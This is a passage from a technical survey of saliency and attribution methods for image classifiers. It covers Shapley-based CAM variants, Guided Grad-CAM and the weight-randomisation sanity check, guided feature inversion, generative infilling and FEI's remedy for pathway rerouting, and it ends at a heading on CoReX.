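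On 2,000 ImageNet images, the drop was 28.0% for Shap-CAM, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 31.5% for Score-CAM, which sets its weights by masking the image with each feature map in turn. These numbers cannot be compared with those for LIFT-CAM, because Zheng and colleagues limited the number of positive pixels in each heatmap. Grad-CAM's drop on the same type of network was about 16 points higher in their test than in the LIFT-CAM test. The methods hardly differed in how much of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object, with 40.45% for Shap-CAM and 39.95% for Grad-CAM.

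Shap-CAM also scores positions in a deep layer rather than patches of the image. Each position in VGG-16's last convolutional layer responds to an area of up to 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of a 224 × 224 image. Stretching the 14 × 14 grid over the image assigns each score to the centre of that area, although the evidence may be elsewhere in it.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, keeps the positions as players but replaces sampling with a Taylor expansion around the intact feature maps. A first-order expansion gives each position its gradient multiplied by its activation, summed over the feature maps. This is HiResCAM, an existing variant of Grad-CAM. Cai's ShapleyCAM adds the second-order term:

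$$\phi_j \approx \nabla U \cdot X_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\,X_j^{\top} H X$$

Here $X$ contains all values of the feature maps, $X_j$ contains only those at position $j$, $U$ is the quantity to be explained, and $H$ (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$. A second backward pass can compute $HX$ without building all of $H$.

In tests on 12 networks with six measures, Cai found that using the Hessian as well as the gradient usually improved the explanations. But because the second derivatives of a ReLU network's raw class score are zero almost everywhere, the extra term has an effect only if $U$ includes a smooth function such as softmax. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ the term is zero, and the method returns 2 and −1, the same values as the rescale rule.

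### Guarantees that the approximations lose

Exact Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its layers compute it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSHAP does not guarantee this property, which they call implementation invariance. For nonnegative inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 1) - q)$ are the same function. At $p = 4$ and $q = 2$, with a baseline of zero, the exact Shapley values are 2 and −1. The rescale rule gives these values for the first version but 3 and −2 for the second. Both pairs sum to the output of 1, so a conservation check would not reveal the error.

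Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for finding faults in a model and generating scientific hypotheses. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either running a method with full guarantees to completion or using a model that people can interpret directly.

Some methods lie between these extremes. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's estimates as biased, meaning that their error does not shrink with more computation. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) sends probability distributions through the layers instead of single activations. It is less biased, but for $d$ inputs it needs between $d$ and about $d^2$ runs, or between 196 and roughly 38,000 for 196 patches. Shapley Explanation Networks make the values easy to estimate by restricting the network's architecture, so they cannot explain a standard, already trained network.

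Even an exact Shapley value depends on the network's output for images unlike any in training. If the baseline is another photograph, these images mix pixels from the two photographs. DeepSHAP runs the network only on the original image and complete baselines, but the quantity it estimates is still an average over mixtures. Methods that remove feature maps have the same problem inside the network, because setting a map to zero may create a set of activations that no photograph could produce.

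A difference from the exact Shapley values is therefore not always a fault. In the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$, suppose that $b$ never occurs without $a$, as a pupil never occurs without an eye. The order that adds $b$ first then includes an impossible image. Without that order, $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores −1, the same as under the rescale rule. The exact match is a coincidence of this small example, but it shows that part of the gap between the two methods can come from images that never occur.

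Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing baselines that resemble the image could reduce the number of unrealistic mixtures. Another remedy is to average over plausible values of the hidden pixels given the visible ones, for instance by generating the missing regions. This requires a model of how pixels depend on one another, and it can give credit to pixels that the network ignores. If two pixels always have the same value and the network uses only one of them, revealing the other still changes the expected output.

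## Multiplying a sharp map by a coarse one

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies two finished maps, a guided backpropagation map that shows fine detail and a Grad-CAM map that shows the region belonging to the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the combination because each map supplies what the other lacks. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation highlighted both animals regardless of the class being explained. Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal, but its map was too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat.

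### How Guided Grad-CAM works

One first computes the guided backpropagation map $G$ at the full resolution of the image. One then computes the Grad-CAM map $L^c$ for class $c$, which measures 14 × 14 in VGG-16, and enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values. The score of pixel $p$ is the product of the two:

$$M^c_p = G_p \cdot \mathrm{enlarge}(L^c)_p$$

For "tiger cat", the product showed the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and left out the dog. Replacing guided backpropagation with deconvolution gave similar pictures, but with more noise and artefacts.

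Multiplying a sharp map by Grad-CAM's coarse one made it easier for people to tell which class the map explained. Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object and asked 43 online workers which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right for 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps and 53.33% of the deconvolution maps. Multiplying either kind by Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61.23%. Guessing would give 50%, and the workers still misread nearly four in ten of the combined maps.

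The researchers also compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the product. Nearly all of the product's agreement with occlusion therefore came from Grad-CAM. Occlusion covers whole patches, so this comparison cannot show whether the product's detail inside a patch is correct.

### What a mask does to the scores

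In this four-pixel example, the sharp map is an LRP map, whose scores are supposed to sum to the network output being explained. The last row shows the product scaled by 1.6 to restore the original sum.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mask | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Product | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Rescaled product | 4.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

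The product no longer conserves relevance. Rescaling repairs the sum, but only by giving pixel 1 credit that belonged to pixels 3 and 4.

Suppose the first two pixels show a cow and the last two show grass, and the network has learned to recognise cows partly by the grass. The relevance map shows this, since the grass has 2 of the 4 units of relevance. In the product, the network appears to have used only the cow.

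A pixel keeps its score only if both maps highlight it. This removes false alarms that appear in only one map, but it also loses any relevant pixel that either map misses. If each map finds 80% of the relevant pixels and their misses are independent, the product keeps only 64%.

### Grad-CAM multiplied by LRP

Dhore and colleagues built a product of this kind in *Enhancing Explainable AI*. Their sharp map comes from composite LRP, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Their coarse map comes from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the positive gradients at each position instead of averaging all gradients equally. The method has four steps:

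1. Subtract a threshold chosen by the user from every value of the Grad-CAM++ map, set negative results to zero and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1. This removes the small positive values that the map has almost everywhere.
2. Average the LRP map over the three colour channels.
3. Multiply the two maps pixel by pixel.
4. Smooth the product with a Gaussian blur.

The blur makes the map easier to read, but it can change the sign of a score. If the four pixels form a row and the blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, pixel 2 changes from −0.5 to ¾ − ¼ = 0.5. Evidence against the class then appears as evidence for it.

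The researchers tested the method on a VGG-16 network with images from ImageNet, without stating how many. The table gives their scores.

| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | LRP | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Average sensitivity to small changes in the image | Lower | 0.216 | 1.324 | 1.165 |
| Share of top pixels inside the object's outline or box | Higher | 0.746 | 0.518 | 0.560 |
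| Sparseness | Higher | 0.422 | 0.629 | 0.836 |
| Random logit | Unclear | 1.000 | 0.635 | 0.806 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the summed scores of a group of pixels with the change in output from removing them. LRP, Grad-CAM and their product all scored close to zero, and the product scored less than half as high as LRP. The product was more robust than LRP and localised better, but Grad-CAM alone did much better on both. The product's infidelity score was close to those of its two components, and no method was best on every image.

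The product outperforms both components only on sparseness, and this gain follows almost directly from the masking. The Gini index measures sparseness; it is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when one pixel has the entire score. In the four-pixel example, multiplication raises the index from 0.25 to 0.68, even though the mask hides half of the net evidence.

The random logit score compares the map for the true class with the map for a random other class. Dhore and colleagues describe it as a distance and therefore count Grad-CAM's 1.000 as the best result. But in *Random Logit Metric*, a documentation page for a different software library, Xplique, the score is a similarity, and 1 means the two maps are identical. If Quantus, the library the researchers used, calculates it the same way, LRP did best and Grad-CAM worst. An exact 1.000 would also be strange for a class-specific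 method, and might mean the test explained the same class twice.

In the researchers' trial on a picture of a fly, the pairings with occlusion and sampled Shapley values looked unclear because they had divided the image into segments and computed one score per segment for these methods. They did the same for LIME and feature ablation (which removes one group of pixels at a time). A map with one value per segment cannot show an outline within a segment, and a smooth mask cannot add one.

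### Where the sharp detail comes from

A more serious problem is that Guided Grad-CAM's sharp detail may have little to do with the network's decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation, which supplies this detail, approximately returns the input image in a network with random weights and enough filters.

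The proof starts with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. For an image patch $y$, filters $w_i$ and weights $V_{ik}$ that connect filter $i$ to class $k$, guided backpropagation sends back

$$\sum_i \max(0, V_{ik})\; w_i\; [\,w_i \cdot y > 0\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the filter responds positively to the patch and 0 otherwise. The forward ReLU thus keeps only filters that point roughly in the same direction as the patch, and the sum of many such filters points in the direction of the patch itself. The backward ReLU keeps only positive class weights. With random weights, their average is the same positive number for every class, so the class drops out.

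The effect appears with just four filters, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), that all have the same positive class weight. The patch (1, 1) activates the first two, which sum to (1, 1). The patch (1, −1) activates the first and the last, which sum to (1, −1). The patch (2, 1) also gives (1, 1), so four filters reproduce patches only roughly. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to bring the error below 0.1.

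The raw gradient lacks the backward ReLU, so positive and negative class weights cancel and the result is noise. Deconvolution lacks the forward ReLU and also gives noise in this simple network. With max pooling added, deconvolution recovers the image, because the pooling layer mostly selects neurons with positive responses and so replaces the missing ReLU. The recovery is never perfect, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in deconvolution's pictures.

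For trained networks, the result is approximate and not proven. Trained filters block some patches, such as those without edges, so the recovery is partial. Nie and colleagues argue that the rest of the process hardly depends on the class, because different neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar distributions of weights. This argument is weak because two neurons can have the same weights in a different order.

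Their experiments are stronger evidence. On 10,000 ImageNet images, they explained two randomly chosen classes per image and measured the distance between the two maps, which was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. In another test, they altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation also gave almost the same map when they replaced the trained fully connected layers with random ones.

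If the sharp map is a filtered copy of the photograph, Guided Grad-CAM is that filtered copy multiplied by a class-specific mask. The product has 50,176 pixels, but almost everything it shows about the class comes from the 196 values of the Grad-CAM grid. The tiger cat's stripes would stand out whether or not the network used them to choose "tiger cat", because they are strong edges inside the highlighted region.

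Image recovery may also partly explain one of Selvaraju and colleagues' results. They showed 54 workers maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. But VGG-16's first filters are smaller than AlexNet's (3 × 3 pixels rather than 11 × 11), and small filters recover an image more accurately, so the workers may have partly preferred VGG-16 for its clearer pictures.

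The balance between the two components can differ in other networks. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 objects. When the question is about the colour of one object, only that object contains the answer, so the relevance should fall on it. The share that did was 0.64 for guided backpropagation but only 0.09 for Grad-CAM, even though the researchers had discarded the cases in which Grad-CAM returned an empty map. Multiplying the two maps, as Guided Grad-CAM does, gave 0.60, slightly worse than guided backpropagation alone.

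This does not contradict the image-recovery result. The question enters the network after the convolutional layers and changes which later neurons fire, and guided backpropagation depends on which neurons fire. When Arras and colleagues applied the guided backpropagation rule only in the convolutional layers, which the question does not reach, the method's accuracy was about 0.10 lower. In an ordinary classifier, by contrast, every neuron below the class scores has the same activation whichever class one explains.

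LRP is a better sharp map here because composite rules make it partly class-specific, and it may not need a mask. According to the review in *Enhancing Explainable AI*, softmax-gradient LRP starts the backward pass from the gradient of the class probability, which reduces relevance that belongs to other classes. FG-CAM, a 2024 method from the Grad-CAM family, refines the coarse map layer by layer, and its developers found the results more faithful than LRP's. Neither method needs a second map, because each makes its own map more specific or more detailed.

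### The weight-randomisation test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. One computes a map, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and computes the map again. The weights are replaced one layer at a time, starting at the output, until all of them are random. If the map hardly changes, it cannot help find a fault in the trained weights.

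The researchers tested an Inception v3 network on ImageNet and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomising the networks changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but not the guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM maps, however much of the network was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM therefore failed the test, although Grad-CAM, one of its two components, passed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues retrained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each digit, and its maps looked plausible. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They also multiplied a fixed image by random numbers and found that the image's structure dominated the result. A product can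 therefore look meaningful because of one component even when the other is noise.

Their results for Grad-CAM were less clear than the summary suggests. By structural similarity, one of their measures for comparing maps, Grad-CAM's maps on ImageNet stayed about as similar after randomisation as those of the two methods that failed. More recent work supports the conclusion that Grad-CAM passes. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) randomised the upper layers of a small network that recognises hand signs, and its Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform.

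Structural similarity is also the measure on which pure noise does best, as Binder and colleagues proved in their criticism of the test, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. The reason lies in one factor of its formula,

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero and therefore a similarity close to zero, which is the ideal result in this test.

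Binder and colleagues argue that strong activations tend to stay important under random weights. They base this argument on a proof for a single neuron with two groups of inputs. If the groups are the same size and every activation in one is at least ten times as strong as any in the other, the probability that the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%. They also point out that nobody deploys a network with random upper layers, so it is unclear which practical property the test measures.

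The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. But if an image contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it before and after randomisation.

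These objections weaken the claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the trained network, but the problem remains for Guided Grad-CAM because Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation maps for two classes in the same intact network, and the maps hardly differed. The sharp component can reflect the features the convolutional layers learned to detect without showing which of them favoured one class over another.

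### Tighter maps can be less faithful

The product of two maps is usually tighter than either one, so it looks more precise. Recent comparisons of Grad-CAM with the tighter maps of Grad-CAM++ suggest that this appearance can be misleading. Ahmed and Syfullah tested both on 200 images of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ highlighted mainly the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond.

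| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average confidence drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |

Deletion measures the class probability as pixels are blurred in order of their scores, and insertion measures it as they are restored. The confidence drop is the fall in probability when the map masks the image. Grad-CAM did better on all three measures. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network combined evidence from the whole hand, so the tighter maps left out context it used.

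The confidence drop exaggerates the difference. A small mask hides more of the image and so lowers the probability even if it selects the best pixels. For example, in *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases, the drop on leaf images was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, but their insertion scores were almost equal, at 0.932 and 0.925, and a random order scored 0.902. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so they are the better evidence in the hand-sign test. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), Grad-CAM had a small lead on both, with 0.744 against 0.712 for insertion and 0.250 against 0.268 for deletion.

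These comparisons are relevant to the hybrid of Grad-CAM and LRP, although none of them tested a product. The hybrid uses Grad-CAM++ as its mask and then narrows the mask further with a threshold. In the four-pixel example, a threshold of 0.5 would turn the mask into 1, 0, 0, 0 and the product into 3, 0, 0, 0. The product's sparseness would rise again, from 0.68 to 0.75, but the threshold would remove the evidence against the class as well as the grass.

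## Combining feature inversion with occlusion

Inversion shows what information a layer has kept, and occlusion shows whether the output depends on it. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) recovered colours and rough contours even from the final class probabilities, but a classifier may use much less information than it preserves.

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, uses inversion and occlusion as separate steps. Shu traces a group of features back to the input to show what it represents, then removes the group inside the network to see how the prediction changes. Removing the groups that ranked highest for that prediction hurt the prediction more than removing random groups in all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size. Guided feature inversion instead combines inversion and occlusion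 in one procedure that optimises a mask over the image.

### From a sliding patch to an optimised mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced occlusion's sliding patch with a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a value from 0 (fully blurred) to 1 (unchanged). Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse:

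$$m^* = \arg\min_m\ \lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x;m)$ is the masked image, $f_c$ is the score of class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for removing a pixel. The goal of the "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that is enough by itself to keep the score high. In the earlier face detector example, a mask can cover both eyes at once, unlike a small patch.

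This freedom also allows masks that exploit the network's weaknesses. In a picture of a cup, the optimised mask added swirls along the rim. In another picture, it added sharp edges to the sky instead of covering the pole it was supposed to remove. Fong and Vedaldi reduced such artefacts by optimising a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring values and shifting the image slightly at random in each step.

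Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the mask's area in advance and searched only among smooth masks. In one example, about 15% of a porcupine picture scored higher than the whole picture. They also used occlusion to select channels of inner layers, and used feature inversion only to show what the selected channels represent.

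### Guided feature inversion step by step

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, give inversion a larger role. They first considered reconstructing an image from a layer's features and scoring each pixel by its relative difference from the original. This gave noisy maps, in which neighbouring pixels of similar colour could have very different scores. They therefore allowed only mixtures of the original image $x$ and a background $p$:

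$$\Phi(x, m) = x \odot m + p \odot (1 - m)$$

The background can be grey, noise or a blurred copy of the image, and their experiments used the blurred copy. The first stage looks for a small mask that still reproduces the original features at layer $l_0$:

$$L_{\text{inversion}} = \big\|f^{\,l_0}(\Phi(x,m)) - f^{\,l_0}(x)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i$$

The first term is the inversion error, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes the average mask value over the $d$ pixels. Suppose a dog and a lawn each fill half of a picture, blurring the dog adds 9 to the inversion error, blurring the lawn adds 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 2. The total is 2 if the mask keeps both, 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 if it keeps only the dog, and 9 + 1 = 10 if it keeps only the lawn, so the mask keeps the dog. Du and colleagues chose the last pooling layer for $l_0$ because the fully connected layers after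 it lose exact positions.

This stage ignores the class. On a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the mask kept both animals. The second stage adds the class $c$:

$$L_{\text{target}} = -f_c\big(\Phi(x,m)\big) + \lambda\, f_c\big(\Phi_{bg}(x,m)\big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i$$

$\Phi_{bg}$ reverses the mask to show only what $\Phi$ hides. The class probability should be high inside the mask and low outside it, which combines the preservation and deletion games. After this stage, the method could highlight either animal, even though the network gave "zebra" a probability of only 0.2%.

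To prevent artefacts, the method doesn't choose pixel values freely. It assembles the mask from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer $l_1$:

$$m = \sum_i \omega_i\, f_i^{\,l_1}(x), \qquad \omega_i \ge 0$$

The method then rescales the mask to between 0 and 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. In VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, it optimises 512 weights instead of 50,176 pixel values. The resulting mask has the same form and coarse 14 × 14 grid as a Grad-CAM map, but its weights are optimised rather than computed by averaging gradients.

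The final version replaces the two area terms with penalties on the weights, $\gamma\|\omega\|_1$ in the first stage and $\delta\|\omega\|_1$ in the second. These penalties favour masks that use few feature maps, but they do not limit the area directly, because halving every weight halves the penalty without changing the rescaled mask.

The first stage takes 10 optimisation steps. The second starts from the resulting weights and takes 70, but its objective no longer includes the inversion error. Inversion therefore affects the final mask only through the starting point, and nothing in the second stage keeps the features close to the original ones.

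### How well the masks locate objects

Du and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region in each of about 48,000 ImageNet images. They counted an error if its overlap with a human-drawn box was less than half the area the two boxes covered together.

| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Real-time saliency (a second network trained to produce masks) | 36.9% |
| Guided feature inversion | 38.2% |
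| Gradient | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Optimised mask of Fong and Vedaldi | 43.2% |
| Class activation mapping | 48.1% |
| LRP | 57.8% |

They copied the other methods' figures from Fong and Vedaldi, who used a different network by default, so some of the differences may come from the networks. In a separate study on the same image collection, a centred box covering half the image had an error of 46.9% without any explanation method.

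The result also depends on which layer supplies the feature maps. Taking them from one convolutional layer earlier raised the error from 38.2% to 49.2%. In another test, on PASCAL VOC photographs, the map's highest point fell inside a box for the right class in 54.7% of cases, compared with 55.0% for Grad-CAM and 48.3% for the centre of the image, so the optimisation gave no advantage over Grad-CAM's single backward pass. All these tests measure agreement with human labels, not faithfulness to the network.

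### Filling the hole with generated content

A blurred or grey region can mislead the network even when the mask is in the right place. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found that about a fifth of the partly greyed images that LIME produced were classified as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a type of mushroom. Blur, by contrast, leaves too much information. After they blurred the bird in 1,000 pictures, a network still named the right species in 26.4% of cases, compared with 13.3% with grey and 8.9% when a generative model filled the hole with plausible background.

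Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used such a model to define what it means to hide a region $r$. The class probability without the region is an average over plausible contents, given the visible rest of the image $x_{\setminus r}$:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p_G(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

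The FIDO method gives each pixel its own probability of being hidden. It samples a batch of masks, fills in the hidden pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. After 300 batches, the probabilities become the attribution map.

FIDO's maps were compact. Chang and colleagues cropped each image to the highlighted region, enlarged the crop, and calculated a score that is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is small and its class probability is high. FIDO scored −0.021 with generated content, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with the average colour. Its localisation error was higher with generated content (57.0%) than with blur (51.6%), perhaps because a small decisive region rarely fills the box around a whole object.

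Generated content also helped other methods, though unevenly. In Agarwal and Nguyen's tests on 2,000 ImageNet images, it lowered the localisation error from 41.9% to 38.95% for sliding-patch occlusion and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. The error for their own optimised mask fell only from 24.4% to 24.03%, a difference of about seven images.

The generator introduces its own biases. Suppose a bird's class probability is 0.9 with its beak and 0.3 without it. If the generator paints a beak back into 80% of the samples, the average probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the beak's measured importance falls from 0.6 to 0.12. A better generator can make this worse. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found that a modern generator rebuilt three covered rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask. Widening the mask by eight pixels removed them, but a wider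 mask also covers neighbouring regions.

A poor generator, by contrast, can produce less natural images than flat colour does when many regions are hidden at once. Lindl and colleagues used a network's features to measure how far LIME's altered images were from real ones. The distance was 6.7 with the modern generator, 30.5 with flat colour and 56.5 with an older generator from the same family, which Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and Nguyen had used.

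For the objective, Chang and colleagues preferred the preservation game because deletion produced more artefacts. Agarwal and Nguyen objected that preservation makes the generator create a whole background from the object alone, and showed bird pictures in which the generator had added feathers and beaks to the background. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports a related problem with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. When it was used to turn an image into the classifier's second choice by refilling more than half of the image, it often simply added another object.

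Agarwal and Nguyen found that generated content made LIME's maps more consistent between runs than uniform grey did. Lindl and colleagues found the reverse when they used each region's average colour instead of grey, with an agreement of 0.889 for the flat colour, 0.852 for the modern generator and 0.723 for the older one. The choice of flat colour may explain part of the difference, and each generator is also a different baseline.

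### The same output by a different internal route

A mask may preserve the class score through features that played no part in the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they optimised masks directly for the insertion test, in which a good map restores the class probability with few pixels. Their method uses five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image and averages them into one map. Without further constraints, it achieved the highest insertion scores of the methods they tested, but its maps were fragmented and noisy.

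They diagnosed rerouting in three ways:

- *Removing the original support.* They switched off channels in the last feature block one by one, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the original prediction most, until the class probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test without these channels. The ratio $\rho$ is the share of the insertion score that survives, so a high value suggests that the masked image uses other channels.
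- *Comparing activations.* They measured how similar the activations were for the masked and the original image.
- *Starting from black.* They optimised masks on a completely black image for each of 999 classes. The mask mixes black with the average image colour, so it can draw a pattern, but the image itself contains no evidence for any class.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradient at each convolutional layer during the optimisation. Let $h$ be a neuron's activation on the original image, $\tilde h$ its activation on the masked image, and $\gamma$ the gradient of the insertion objective with respect to $\tilde h$. Adding a penalty for the distance between $h$ and $\tilde h$, weighted by $|\gamma|$, gives the gradient

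$$\tilde\gamma = \gamma + |\gamma|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde h - h)$$

If $h = 2$, $\tilde h = 3$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, an optimisation step would push the activation even higher, but the two terms cancel and prevent the step. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the step goes ahead and moves the activation back towards 2. The gradient doubles to 1, but the learning rate compensates for this. This variant is called value matching. A looser variant only stops neurons that were inactive on the original image from becoming more active.

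The nested masks and ClipGrad together form Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation (FEI). FEI's penalty has the same purpose as the inversion error in guided feature inversion, but applies at every convolutional layer and throughout the optimisation. The table gives results for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | $\rho$ (lower is better) | Similarity of activations | Black images that reached the requested class |
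|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.537 | – |
| Smooth masks of Fong and colleagues | 0.473 | 0.368 | 0.583 | – |
| Nested masks without ClipGrad | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.344 | 94.7% |
| FEI, value matching | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.688 | 0.1% |
| FEI, looser variant | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.658 | 0.1% |

Without ClipGrad, 79% of the insertion score remained after the channels behind the original prediction were switched off. Value matching reduced this to 36%, but also lowered the insertion score by nearly a third. On ResNet-50, $\rho$ fell from 0.822 to 0.422. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly affected any method, so the effect depended on which channels were switched off.

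Similar activations are weak evidence for FEI, because ClipGrad controls the similarity directly. The value of $\rho$ is more independent, but it can miss failures. A third variant, which only stops activations from falling below their original values, had an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG-16, yet 95.2% of its black images reached the requested class. Hiding pixels always changes some activations, and Zhang and McMillan do not specify how high $\rho$ must be for a map to count as unfaithful.

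The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues had a $\rho$ similar to Grad-CAM's, so optimising a mask does not by itself cause severe rerouting. Zhang and McMillan didn't test guided feature inversion. Its coarse grid limits swirls and sharp edges, but its second stage has no term that would prevent rerouting. Keeping the inversion error in that stage would be a simple change to test.

### Cost compared with a single backward pass

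Guided feature inversion needs about 150 forward and 150 backward passes per map, because each of its 70 class-specific steps evaluates both the masked image and its complement. The times in the table come from different hardware and networks, so they indicate only orders of magnitude.

| Method | Work per map | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0.005 s |
| FEI, value matching | 500 optimisation steps | 1.6 s |
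| Guided feature inversion | 80 optimisation steps | 8.0 s |
| LIME with a modern generator | About 1,000 filled images | 12–13 s |
| Smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, six areas | 9,600 optimisation steps | 33.5 s |
| FIDO | 300 batches of filled images | About 60 s |

FEI takes more steps than guided feature inversion but less time per map, partly because Zhang and McMillan processed many images at once, while Du and colleagues processed them one by one.

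Training a second network to predict the mask avoids running an optimisation for each image. The real-time saliency method works this way, and it had the lowest localisation error in Du and colleagues' comparison. But *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) points out that training such a network takes a lot of data, which rules out this approach for small datasets.

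## Turning relevance maps into logic rules

A heatmap of a teapot can highlight the handle and the spout, but it cannot show that the network needs both, or that the spout must be to the right of the handle. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, give further examples of what heatmaps leave out. If a wheel rim passes inspection because all its blowholes are smaller than half a millimetre, a heatmap can mark every blowhole but cannot show the size limit. A heatmap also cannot highlight the absence of a weapon in someone's hand. Windows above one another suggest a tower and windows side by side suggest a bungalow, but a heatmap would just highlight the windows in both cases.

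CoReX (concept- and relation-based explainer) adds this information by combining LRP with logic rules. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) use a variant of LRP to find the parts that mattered in each image, and a rule-learning program to describe how those parts are positioned relative to one another.

### Relevance for one filter at a time

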